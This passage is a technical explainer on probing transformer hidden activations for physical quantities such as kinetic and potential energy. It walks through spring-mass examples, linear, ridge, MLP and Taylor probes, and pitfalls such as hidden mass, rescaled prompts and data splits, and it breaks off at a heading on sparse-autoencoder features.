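# Probing transformer hidden activations for physical quantities such as energy

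## What it means to look for energy inside a transformer

Probing a transformer for physical quantities means testing whether the numbers it computes on the way to its output track quantities such as energy, speed or momentum. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many models of video and physical simulation. Researchers feed the network data from a physical system, such as a list of positions or a video of a rolling ball, then record its internal numbers and compare them with the system's physical quantities. This is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

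Researchers look for energy inside a transformer partly because scientists increasingly use trained networks as fast substitutes for simulators and want to know whether these networks follow the physics. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, point out that people often treat a successful probe for energy as a reason to trust such a model. How much trust is justified depends on some distinctions that are easy to overlook.

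### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. In a language model, a token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single digit. In a video model, it is usually a small patch of the picture over a few frames. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks.

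Each block has two steps. The attention step moves information between token positions, so that the vector at the latest position can take in what came before. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives; each computes an output and adds it on. For one token position, with h(l) for the vector that enters block l, this gives:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

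*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the blocks have added so far. After the last block, the model converts the total into a prediction, which for a language model is a probability for every possible next token.

Because each block adds its output to the stream, whatever an early block contributes stays there unless a later block cancels it. The design also doesn't reserve any particular entry of the vector for a particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get the same behaviour. A quantity such as energy may therefore lie along a direction, which is a weighted mix of many coordinates, rather than in a single coordinate.

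Recording an activation means copying h(l) at a chosen token position while the model runs. A few lines of code, known as a hook, make the copy without changing the model's weights or output. In Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, the vector has 5,120 coordinates and there are 40 blocks, so a single token position yields about 200,000 numbers. Researchers repeat this for many inputs to build a table for each block, with one row per recording and 5,120 columns. They then pair each row with the true value of the quantity they are looking for.

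### Energy in a system of masses and springs

The standard test systems are masses joined by springs. Kinetic energy T is the energy of motion. Potential energy V is the energy stored in stretched or compressed springs. For masses m on a line, with positions x and velocities v, and springs with stiffness k and natural length l:

T = sum over the masses of ½ m v²

V = sum over the springs of ½ k (l − distance between the two masses)²

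Total energy is E = T + V, where T is kinetic energy and V is potential energy. Physicists derive the equations of motion from the Lagrangian, L = T − V.

A single mass on a spring shows how the four behave. In this example, a mass m of 2 kg is attached to a spring with a stiffness k of 8 newtons per metre, and the spring's other end is fixed to a wall. The mass is pulled 0.5 m from its resting point and released, with no friction. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) generates its training data from the standard solution, which depends on the angular frequency √(k/m), here 2 radians per second. Measured from the resting point, the position is x = 0.5 cos(2t), and the velocity is v = −sin(2t). A full swing takes about 3.14 seconds. The table covers the first half of the swing, in steps of one twelfth of a full swing.

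| Time (s) | x (m) | v (m/s) | T (J) | V (J) | E (J) | L (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.26 | 0.433 | −0.500 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0.250 | −0.866 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.79 | 0 | −1.000 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | −0.250 | −0.866 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.31 | −0.433 | −0.500 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
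| 1.57 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Energy passes back and forth between T and V twice in every full swing, and L oscillates between −1 and 1 joule. E stays constant, which is what physicists mean by a conserved quantity. Releasing the same mass from 1 m would make E 4 joules, again at every step. Since T, V and L change during a run but E differs only from one run to another, a search for E has to compare runs.

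### Why physics makes a convenient test

Energy in a simulation is easier to label than sarcasm in text, because people must label the sentences and will disagree. A simulator computes positions and velocities, so the true energy is available at every time step, for as many runs as needed. *RigidBench* (2026), a benchmark of colliding objects for video models, takes its probing targets from the simulator's record of every object in every frame.

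Energy is also convenient because it never appears in the input. A typical prompt contains only positions, so to compute energy the model would have to infer velocities from successive positions, then take squares and a sum. If the activations track energy, plain copying of the input is therefore a poor explanation, though not an impossible one, since V depends on position alone. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) adds that text is full of human concepts, so it is not very surprising when a language model's activations line up with them. Arrays of simulation data contain no such vocabulary, which gives less reason to expect a match in advance.

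Positions alone can determine the energy per kilogram but not the energy itself. In the spring example, changing the mass to 4 kg and the spring constant to 16 newtons per metre leaves the motion identical, because only the ratio k/m affects it, but the energy becomes 2 joules. So across runs with different hidden masses, no model could recover E exactly from positions.

### Probes, and where the practice came from

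The usual tool is the linear probe. Researchers fit one weight per coordinate of the recorded vectors, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known quantity. They then score the fit on held-out examples. The model stays frozen. In the spring example, suppose two coordinates held x² and v². A probe with weights 4 and 1 would return the energy exactly, since V = 4x² and T = v² for these values of m and k. Suppose instead that the coordinates held x and v. These would determine the energy, but no weighted sum of them would equal it, because the energy is the same at x and −x. A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of the coordinates recovers the energy, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the activations lack the information.

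Alain and Bengio (2016) named the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained probes to predict an image's class from each layer of an image classifier. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the probe's error fell almost continuously from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. They explained that a later layer can't contain more information about the class than an earlier one, because it computes everything from what the earlier one passes on, but it can arrange that information so that a linear probe can use it more easily. Researchers in language processing were doing similar work at the time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces the practice back to studies of word vectors from 2015.

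*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) introduced SciNet, a network that had to compress its observations into a few numbers before answering a question about a physical system. Given the positions of a damped pendulum, SciNet used one number for the frequency and one for the damping, and left the spare ones at zero. For two colliding particles, it used total angular momentum, a conserved quantity. Nobody had supplied these concepts, but the bottleneck helped considerably, because it forced the network to be concise and gave the researchers few places to look. A transformer has thousands of coordinates at every block and no comparable pressure to represent information compactly.

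Research on large language models brought the two strands together. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. On held-out names, the probe on the largest model explained 91% of the variance. Kantamneni and colleagues trained very small transformers only on oscillating springs, then looked inside them for the intermediate results of known numerical methods. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed video encoders for the speed, acceleration and direction of a simulated ball. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) used similar methods on models that generate video. Fear and colleagues studied Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of fluids and other continuous systems. When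 they added a "vortex" direction to its activations, vortices appeared in a flow that would otherwise have stayed smooth.

### The typical finding and what it leaves open

Probes often recover the quantity weakly in the early blocks, best somewhere in the middle, and a little less well towards the output. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, report this pattern in Qwen3-14B as it continues the motion of masses on springs. The pattern is clear for T, V and L and less so for the constant E. Joseph and colleagues also describe a mid-depth peak in video encoders. In image classifiers, by contrast, Alain and Bengio saw a steady rise with depth, because training requires the class to be easy to read from the last layer. Training a forecaster imposes no such requirement for energy.

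Summarizing such a curve as "the model computes the energy in its middle layers" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Is the association real?** With 5,120 coordinates to choose from, some will correlate with almost anything by luck, and an untrained network can score above chance because its input already has structure.
- **What does the depth mean?** A falling curve could mean that later blocks erase the quantity, or that they rearrange it into a form the probe cannot read.
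- **Does the model use it?** The quantity may be present in the activations and have no effect on the forecast.

The last of these depends on the difference between decodable and used quantities. A quantity is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations on fresh data. It is used if changing the model's internal value of the quantity changes the output in the way one would expect from the new value. For example, a car's speed is decodable from the pitch of its engine, but muffling the engine does not slow the car, because the sound does not turn the wheels.

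The mass on the spring allows a sharper version. With the time step of the table, this rule forecasts the motion perfectly:

next position = 1.732 × current position − previous position

Applied to the first two rows, the rule gives 1.732 × 0.433 − 0.500 = 0.250, which matches the third. The rule holds for both small and large swings, and it doesn't use energy. Suppose a network forecasts with this rule, and its activations also contain x² and v² left over from some other step. A linear probe would recover the energy perfectly from those activations. Overwriting x² and v² would change the probe's output but not the forecast.

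A probe cannot show whether a model uses the energy information in a layer or merely contains it. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so its score depends only on the contents of that layer, not on what later layers do with them. Liao and Cao observed this problem in practice with a small feed-forward network that they trained to predict the next state of a pendulum. They could read the energy from its hidden layer almost perfectly, but when they replaced the energy value in that layer with the value from a different state, the prediction hardly changed, no more than after a similar change in a random direction.

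## Choosing the physical system, the quantity and the place to read

Before researchers fit a probe, they choose a physical system, a quantity to look for, and a point in the model at which to record activations. These choices set limits that later analysis can't remove. For example, if the input doesn't determine the energy, no method will find the exact energy in the activations. The energy study by Song and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, is a useful example because each of its choices has a visible drawback. The researchers posted it in August 2025 and had rewritten much of it by August 2026, changing the prompt format and adding analyses.

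### Three masses on a line

The system is a chain of three masses joined by two springs, which slides along a line without friction and is not attached to a wall. For each trajectory, the researchers draw the masses, spring stiffnesses, natural lengths and starting state at random. They simulate the motion and record the three positions every 0.1 time units. The motion combines two oscillations of different frequencies, so it is harder to predict than a single oscillation but still regular.

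A language model takes text, so the researchers write out the positions digit by digit, after a short description of the task. One time step looks like this:

`|0.531|0.123|0.912>>`

A bar precedes each position, and the double arrow ends the step. The method adapts one from *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which found that forecasts depend heavily on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-3 splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change the whole split. Qwen3 gives every digit its own token, so nearby positions usually have similar token sequences.

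If every digit, decimal point and delimiter is one token, writing numbers this way takes 19 tokens per time step and almost 10,000 for 512 steps. Rounding to three decimals also limits how precisely the model can infer velocity. In one of the study's examples, x1 moves from 0.855 to 0.858 in a single step, but the true change could be anything from 0.002 to 0.004. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of velocity, so this mass's true kinetic energy could be between 0.44 and 1.78 times an estimate based on these two numbers. The model has to combine more time steps to get a better estimate.

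Song and colleagues vary the history length from 32 to 512 steps (3.2 to 51.2 time units) and forecast the next 32 steps. This lets them check whether forecasts and internal correlations improve together. The forecasts improve with longer histories.

### Supplying two positions and forecasting the third

At every forecast step, the researchers insert the true x1 and x2 and let the model generate only x3. After `|0.855|0.915|`, for instance, the model writes 0.941. The generated x3 values stay in the context for later steps. Inserting the true x1 and x2 gives the researchers one well-defined prediction point per step and prevents errors in those two variables from building up.

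It also opens a shortcut that has nothing to do with energy. This is a derivation from the equations of the chain, not a finding of the study. No outside force acts on the chain, so its total momentum is constant and its centre of mass moves at a constant velocity:

m1 x1 + m2 x2 + m3 x3 = A + B t

Here A and B are constants for the trajectory. Solving for x3 gives a weighted sum of x1, x2 and the time, plus a constant. Suppose the three masses are equal and the chain as a whole is at rest, with positions 0, 1.10 and 1.90. The positions then always add up to 3.00. If the next prompt gives x1 = 0.02 and x2 = 1.05, x3 must be 1.93.

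A model could therefore estimate four numbers from the history and forecast x3 without representing springs, velocities or energy. Rescaling the positions would change the four numbers but not the rule. A longer history would also help the model estimate the numbers, because it would average out the rounding. Accurate forecasts of x3 are thus weak evidence that Qwen3-14B has worked out the dynamics, although this doesn't show that it uses the shortcut. Attaching the chain to a wall would remove the shortcut, because the wall would exert an outside force. Asking the model to generate all three positions would also remove it.

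### Keeping the best and worst runs

The researchers kept 20 valid predictions and 20 failed ones from 500 trajectories. They scored forecasts by calculating one error for the positions and one for the changes between successive positions, each divided by the spread of the true values. The combined score is the square root of the sum of their squares. The second error penalizes forecasts that settle at the average position, which can look acceptable on position error alone. A flat forecast at the average has an error of about 1 on each measure, giving a combined score of about 1.4, compared with 0 for a perfect forecast.

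The failed runs serve as a comparison group because they used the same model and the same kind of prompt. Keeping only the extremes makes the contrast clear, but it leaves out 92% of the trajectories. The two groups may also differ physically. If slow oscillations are easier to forecast, the valid group will contain more of them, and a difference in correlation could come from the trajectories instead of the model's success. In failed runs, the context also fills up with wrong values of x3, so an energy label calculated from the simulation describes a different motion from the one in the text.

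The selection also leaves only 20 distinct values of the total energy E. The 640 recordings come from 20 runs of 32 steps each, and E is constant within a run.

### One token or an average over many

Song and colleagues record the residual stream at the bar just before x3. Attention in a language model covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at this bar can depend on the entire history and the current x1 and x2, but not on the current x3, which the model has not yet written. The potential energy V at this moment depends on x3, so matching it perfectly would require the model to predict x3. However, the previous x3 is only 0.1 time units old, and using it would give nearly the same answer.

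A less obvious drawback of reading at the bar is that the model's forecast may not be complete there. The next token is the digit before the decimal point, which is nearly always 0 because the study's scaling makes almost all positions smaller than 1. The model writes the informative digits at later tokens and can compute part of the forecast there. Those tokens can attend back to the bar, so information stored at the bar may still matter, but a weak correlation there could mean that the model holds the energy at another token.

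A video encoder has no comparable "about to answer" position, because it processes all the patches of a clip together. Joseph and colleagues mostly average the activations over all patches and fit a linear probe to the result, so they don't have to guess which patches hold the information. But averaging dilutes information held in only a few patches. If 10 patches out of 1,000 carry a ball's speed, averaging shrinks their contribution a hundredfold. They acknowledge that averaging can hide structure in space or time, so they also train probes that keep the patches separate.

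Averaging activations over time would cause a particular problem for energy. In the example of the 2 kg mass on a spring, T and V both average 0.5 joules over a full swing, which is half of E, and L averages zero. After averaging, activations that tracked T would look the same as activations that tracked V or E. The balls in the video study move in straight lines at constant velocity or under controlled acceleration, so a single value per clip loses less there. For an oscillator, recording at one token per time step is better because it preserves the exchange between T and V.

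### When positions do not determine energy

One limit on the choice of quantity is that positions alone don't determine the energy, as the spring example showed. At an amplitude of 0.5 m, a 1 kg mass on a 4 N/m spring moves exactly like a 2 kg mass on an 8 N/m spring, but has an energy of 0.5 joules instead of 1. Both runs produce the same prompt and, apart from random sampling, the same activations, so no probe can return the right energy for both.

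The three-mass chain has the same ambiguity. Multiplying all the masses and stiffnesses by the same factor multiplies every force by that factor but leaves every acceleration unchanged. The positions therefore stay the same, while T, V, L and E are all multiplied by the factor. Song and colleagues draw new masses and stiffnesses for each trajectory and show neither in the prompt, so even a model that forecasts perfectly could not compute E exactly.

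In *PHAST*, Bhardwaj and Bajaj (2026) discuss the same problem for forecasting models that receive only positions. Different combinations of mass, potential energy and friction can produce identical motion, which they call gauge freedom. Specifying either the mass or the potential makes the remaining quantities recoverable. Their experiments show that a model can also forecast well without recovering the physics. On a double pendulum with air resistance, a version of their model given only part of the physics had a forecasting error of 0.526, against 0.532 for a version given the full mass and potential. The second version recovered the air resistance almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00, while the first scored −1.09, worse than always guessing the average.

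The correlation with E can be high despite this ambiguity. Suppose masses vary evenly between 1 and 2 kg, and energy per kilogram varies evenly and independently between 0 and 1. A model that encodes the energy per kilogram exactly, but has no information about the mass, would then have a value that correlates with E at 0.93. A researcher could easily report this value as a representation of energy, although the model lacks the mass needed to compute energy.

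Liao and Cao avoid the problem in their pendulum experiment. Their network receives the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and they define the energy as ½ω² − g cos θ, where g is the strength of gravity. The formula contains no hidden mass, so the input determines the energy. Even then, a probe may not recover the energy fully. For an orbiting body in a chaotic regime, they recovered it only partially, with an R² of 0.80.

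### What rescaling does to the amplitude

The prompt may also hide the size of the motion. Gruver and colleagues rescale each series before turning it into text, so that large numbers don't waste tokens. Song and colleagues adopt their formula:

scaled position = (position − b) / a

where b = minimum − 0.3 × (maximum − minimum)

The divisor a is the 99th percentile of the series after b is subtracted.

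The 2 kg mass on a spring with a stiffness of 8 N/m, released at 0.5 m, moves between −0.5 and 0.5 m. The formula gives b = −0.8, which shifts the range to 0.3 to 1.3, and dividing by an a of about 1.3 gives 0.23 to 1.00. For a release at 1 m, b is −1.6, the shifted range is 0.6 to 2.6, and the scaled range is again 0.23 to 1.00. The two prompts are therefore the same, although the energies are 1 and 4 joules. The rescaling removes the amplitude and therefore the energy per kilogram, which the unscaled positions would have determined.

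Doubling all the chain's distances, including the natural lengths of the springs, also leaves the scaled text unchanged but multiplies the energy by four. So if the labels are energies in the simulator's own units, the prompt omits both the overall scale of the masses and stiffnesses and the overall scale of the distances.

The researchers' examples don't fit the formula, so they may not have applied it as written. The divisor can't exceed 1.3 times the range, so every scaled value should be at least 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. But the sample time step has the positions 0.531, 0.123 and 0.912, and 0.123 is below that minimum. This could happen if a mass left the range used to set the scale, but the example may also be purely illustrative. The August 2025 version has a sample series that starts at −1.348, although the formula can't produce negative numbers from the series it scales.

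Gruver and colleagues also describe a simpler scaler that divides without shifting, which would allow negative values. This scaler also removes the amplitude if the mass swings around zero, but the prompt would retain some information about amplitude if the mass swings around another point. For example, around a point 3 m from the origin, an amplitude of 0.5 m gives scaled positions from 0.71 to 1.00, and an amplitude of 1 m gives 0.50 to 1.00. Working out how much of E Qwen3-14B could have inferred therefore requires the actual prompts as well as the formula.

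### Why T, V and L are not three separate tests

A second limit concerns the relationship between the quantities. Without friction, E is constant along a trajectory, so T determines the other two:

V = E − T

L = T − V = 2T − E

A Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between two series fits a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to one series, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation, and multiplying by a negative number only reverses the sign. Song and colleagues use the absolute value. Because energy is conserved within a trajectory, T, V and L can be converted into one another by these operations, so every activation has exactly the same absolute correlation with all three, whatever the model does. The correlation with E is undefined because E doesn't vary.

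The study pools time steps from many trajectories, so the equality is no longer exact. The spring example shows how much pooling changes. Suppose an activation equals T at every step. One can correlate it with each quantity over a half swing at 1 joule, and then over two half swings together, one at 1 joule and one at 4 joules:

| Quantity | Absolute correlation, one run | Absolute correlation, two runs pooled |
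|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 0.31 |
| L | 1 | 0.81 |
| E | undefined | 0.59 |

Only differences in energy between runs distinguish T, V and L. With 20 trajectories per group, there are only 20 values of E to distinguish them, however many time steps the researchers record. If the curves for T, V and L rise and fall together across the blocks, they mostly repeat one result. A clear gap between the curves would be more informative, because it would have to come from differences between runs.

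The pooled column also weakens an argument in the August 2025 version. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features. They selected the features that correlated most with E and checked whether those with higher correlations with E also had higher correlations with T and V. They treated agreement as a sign that the features encode information about energy and don't just happen to match its value. But runs with more total energy have more kinetic and potential energy on average, which is why T correlates with E at 0.59 in the example. A feature made of E plus unrelated noise would correlate with T at exactly 0.59 times its correlation with E, and its correlation with V would also be a fixed multiple of its correlation with E. Agreement across many such features would be perfect, so the test can't distinguish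 a feature that reflects the physics from one that merely happens to be larger in runs with more energy.

That version also included pendulums coupled by springs. Gravity makes the choice of target more arbitrary for these systems, because gravitational potential energy depends on which height is set to zero. If one run has a total mass of 3 kg and an energy of 10 joules, and another has 6 kg and 5 joules, lowering the zero level by 1 m changes the energies to about 39 and 64 joules. This reverses their order, although neither motion has changed. When masses vary between runs, a correlation with E across runs therefore depends partly on the choice of zero height. Springs don't have this problem, since their energy is conventionally zero at their natural length.

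### Rules for choosing a target

These limits suggest some checks that researchers can make before recording any activations.

1. Look for two runs that would produce the same prompt but have different target values. If there are any, change the target or add the missing information to the prompt. For the chain, one could fix the masses across all runs or calculate the energy from the scaled positions. Bhardwaj and Bajaj give their oscillators a mass of 1, which makes energy and energy per unit mass the same number. Joseph and colleagues measure a ball's speed in pixels per frame, which a model can work out from the video without knowing how far away the ball is.

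2. Correlate the candidate quantities with one another, both within runs and across them. If two are nearly interchangeable in the data, treat them as one target. To claim that activations track V in particular, show that they still do after removing everything T can predict.

3. Let the target vary within a run where possible. A little friction does this for E. One of Bhardwaj and Bajaj's oscillators has a damping coefficient of 0.1, at which energy falls by roughly 27% over 3.2 time units, the length of the KAIST forecast. Since E is no longer constant, V and L also stop being exact functions of T. If E has to stay constant, the number of runs is the sample size that matters.

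4. Prefer quantities that aren't weighted sums of numbers the model must read or predict anyway. Momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, so a linear probe can assemble it from activations that hold only the velocities. Liao and Cao treat linear momentum as a confounded case for this kind of reason and get their cleanest results with energy and angular momentum, which are nonlinear.

5. Choose the token position before looking at the correlations, and work out what the model can know there. At the bar before x3, the fair target is a quantity that the history and the current x1 and x2 determine. If researchers try several positions, they should pick one on some of the trajectories and report its score on the others.

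## Measuring how well activations track the quantity

After recording the activations and the true values of the quantity, researchers measure how closely the two are related. Methods range from correlating the quantity with one coordinate at a time to training a small neural network to predict it from the whole activation vector. More flexible methods can detect the quantity in more forms, but they can also compute it from other information in the activations, so a high score is weaker evidence that the transformer had already computed it.

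### Correlating single coordinates

Song and colleagues use the simplest method, the absolute Pearson correlation. For one coordinate h and a quantity Q:

|r| = |covariance of h and Q| / (standard deviation of h × standard deviation of Q)

They calculate this for each of the 5,120 coordinates at a block of Qwen3-14B and report the 30 highest values. The method has no weights to fit, so it is quick and works with only 640 recordings.

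Correlating single coordinates with a quantity can miss nonlinear relationships. If a coordinate holds the position x of the mass on a spring, its correlation with the potential energy V is zero over a full swing, because V is the same at x and −x. The method also can't combine coordinates. In the pooled spring runs, the kinetic energy T and V each correlate with the total energy E at only 0.59, so two coordinates holding T and V would both look like poor matches for E, even though E is their sum.

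The 30 highest values may also all come from one signal. If the model writes the same oscillating signal into 30 coordinates, all 30 correlate highly with T, but together they contain no more information than any one of them.

### Why the result depends on the axes

A larger problem is that the correlation of a single coordinate depends on how the model happens to lay out its information. Suppose a model represents a quantity q, with a variance of 1, by adding q times a vector of length 5 to the residual stream. The vector points equally along all 5,120 coordinates, so each coordinate receives q times 5/√5,120, or about 0.07. Each coordinate also carries independent noise with a variance of 1. With unlimited data, the correlation between any one coordinate and q is:

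0.07 / √(0.07² + 1) ≈ 0.07

A researcher looking at single coordinates would find almost nothing. But a weighted sum along the direction of the vector adds up the 5,120 small contributions, while the noise mostly cancels. The sum equals 5q plus noise with a variance of 1, so its correlation with q is:

5 / √(5² + 1) ≈ 0.98

If the model spreads the same signal over only k coordinates, each of them correlates with q at 5/√(k + 25). The information stays the same, but the single-coordinate result changes enormously:

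| Coordinates that share the signal | Correlation of each one | Correlation along the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 5,120 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

If the 30 highest correlations rise from one block to the next, the model may have concentrated the same information in fewer coordinates without adding any.

There is no architectural reason to expect such concentration. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices without changing the model's behaviour. Yet trained transformers often have a few coordinates with unusually large values. Researchers call this a privileged basis because the coordinate axes matter more than arbitrary directions. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attributed the privileged basis to Adam, a standard algorithm for training transformers.

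Adam divides the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Because it does this for every weight separately, rotating the axes changes the updates. In the first step of training, a gradient along a single coordinate produces an update of size 1, in arbitrary units. The same gradient spread evenly over two coordinates produces an update of 1 in each, or 1.41 overall. Training can therefore favor particular coordinates even though the architecture doesn't.

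High single-coordinate correlations in Qwen3-14B are thus plausible, but low ones wouldn't rule out a representation spread over many coordinates. Researchers can apply a random rotation to the recorded vectors and recompute the correlations. If the highest correlations drop sharply, the signal was concentrated on particular coordinates.

### Fitting a probe to the whole vector

A linear probe avoids most of this dependence by giving every coordinate a weight:

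predicted Q = w · h + b

With 5,120 weights and 640 recordings, however, ordinary regression can match any set of target values exactly, including random numbers. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses w and b to minimize:

sum over recordings of (Q − w · h − b)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers choose it using some of the training data and leave the test data untouched.

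The penalty lets the probe find a signal that is spread over more coordinates than there are recordings. When λ is very large, each weight becomes proportional to the covariance between its coordinate and q. In the example with 5,120 coordinates, 640 independent recordings would estimate each covariance of 0.07 with an error of about 0.04. Each estimate is poor, but a probe that uses all of them would still correlate with q at about 0.97 on new data.

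The usual score is R² on held-out data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between Q and its mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the mean. It is stricter than the correlation between predicted and true values, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) introduces a small model of the same name, trained to predict how simulated scenes respond to actions, and compares it with others, including DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder. In a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, linear probes for the agent's location had nearly equal correlations, 0.977 for DINO-WM and 0.974 for LeWorldModel, but their mean squared errors were 1.888 and 0.052. The other results suggest that the researchers scaled the locations to a variance of about 1. If so, the DINO-WM probe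 had an R² of about −0.9, much worse than guessing the mean.

#### Splitting the data by trajectory

Held-out data must come from different trajectories from the training data. Successive recordings in a trajectory are only 0.1 time units apart and share almost the whole prompt. If researchers split time steps between the training and test sets at random, most test recordings have a near-copy in the training set.

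This matters most for E, which is constant within a run. With 5,120 coordinates, a probe can easily learn to identify each of the 20 runs from some fixed feature of its prompt and output that run's energy. It could do the same with 20 random numbers in place of the energies. Training on 16 runs and testing on the other four prevents this, because the test runs have energies that were not in the training data. Rotating the test set through all 20 runs uses the data more fully.

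#### Standardizing each block

The ridge penalty depends on the size of the activations. Each block adds to the residual stream, so its values are often larger in later blocks. A probe there needs smaller weights to produce the same output, so it is penalized less.

A single coordinate that holds an exact copy of the quantity shows how large the effect can be. With 640 recordings, λ = 640 and a quantity with a variance of 1, the probe's R² depends only on the scale of the copy:

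| Standard deviation of the coordinate | R² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9999 |

If the activations grew like this with depth, the probe's score would climb steeply even if every block contained the same information. To avoid this, researchers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation at each block, computing both from the training trajectories only. Standardizing each coordinate separately enlarges coordinates that contain little but noise and makes the result depend on the axes again. Dividing the whole vector at a block by one number keeps the probe's predictions the same under any rotation.

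A probe can predict the energy E with a high held-out R² even if the model never combined the activation coordinates to compute it. If one coordinate holds the kinetic energy T and another holds the potential energy V, the probe adds them to get E.

### Nonlinear probes

To find quantities that a linear probe misses, researchers usually train a small neural network, or MLP probe, with one hidden layer:

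predicted Q = w₂ · max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The maximum replaces negative values with zero, which lets the probe approximate curved functions such as squares. But a probe with 100 hidden units on Qwen3-14B's residual stream has about 512,000 parameters, compared with 5,121 for a linear probe. With so many parameters, the probe may learn during its own training to calculate the energy from positions and velocities.

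Maes and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to the same vectors, and their results sometimes differed considerably. The table shows the correlations between predicted and true values on three simulated tasks: a robot arm moving a cube, an agent pushing a T-shaped block, and an agent crossing two rooms.

| Model and quantity | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, position of the arm's tip | 0.991 | 0.998 |
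| LeWorldModel, angle of the T-shaped block | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| LeWorldModel, velocity of the arm's joints | 0.095 | 0.386 |
| LeWorldModel, agent's position in two rooms | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DINO-WM, agent's position in two rooms | 0.824 | 0.999 |

In the two-room task, a linear probe recovers the agent's position much better from LeWorldModel's vectors than from DINO-WM's, while an MLP probe does almost equally well on both. DINO-WM's vectors therefore contain the position, but not in a form that a weighted sum can fully recover.

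The result for joint velocity is harder to interpret. LeWorldModel's encoder processes one still frame at a time, and a still frame doesn't show how fast an arm is moving. In the training data, a scripted policy controls the arm, so an arm in a given pose tends to move in a particular way. The MLP probe probably relies on such regularities. The probe's correlation of 0.386 is therefore not good evidence that the model represents velocity. DINO-WM also encodes frames individually, yet even its linear probe reaches 0.763.

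In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) used a readout with no fitted weights. For pairs of frames, they correlated the distance between the two frames' vectors with the difference between the objects' states. For LeWorldModel on the robot-arm task, the correlation was only 0.020, although Maes and colleagues had read the position of the arm's tip almost perfectly from their version of the model.

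Distances between activation vectors don't depend on the choice of axes, but they give every direction equal weight, so noise in thousands of directions can hide a signal in one. In the 5,120-coordinate example, the squared distance between two vectors would correlate with the squared difference in q at only about 0.33. Distance is still useful when the model's application relies on it. LeWorldModel, for example, plans by choosing actions that bring its predicted vector closer to the goal's vector. In a task with two balls, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of about zero for the ball the model controlled, and planning almost always failed.

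#### The Taylor probe

An MLP probe applies a nonlinear function to the activations. The Taylor probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in their oscillator study, applies one to the quantity. It looks for a polynomial of Q that a weighted sum of the coordinates can match:

a₁Q + a₂Q² + … + aₙQⁿ ≈ w · h + b

A network may store a convenient function of a number instead of the number itself. For example, it could multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms. This is the reason for using a polynomial, which with enough terms can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range.

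The researchers use canonical correlation analysis to find the coefficients. Given two groups of variables, here the powers of Q and the coordinates of h, this method finds a weighted sum of each group such that the correlation between the two sums is as high as possible. If the best polynomial is a₁Q, the method reduces to a linear probe.

The mass on a spring shows how the three probes differ. We assume that the data cover complete swings of different sizes and are sufficient to fit each probe well. Each score is the highest R² that the probe could achieve, which for the Taylor probe means the R² of the best polynomial.

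| Target | Contents of the activations | Linear | MLP | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | x² and v² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | x and v | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| v | v² | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second case, the activations determine the energy, but no function of E equals a weighted sum of x and v. In the third, the Taylor probe gives a perfect score even though v² doesn't show whether the mass is moving left or right. A high Taylor score means the activations encode some function of the quantity, which may be much less informative than the quantity itself. Researchers should therefore report the polynomial along with the score. They should also test the fit on held-out trajectories, because with more coordinates than recordings, canonical correlation analysis can match any quantity perfectly.

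### Sparse-autoencoder features

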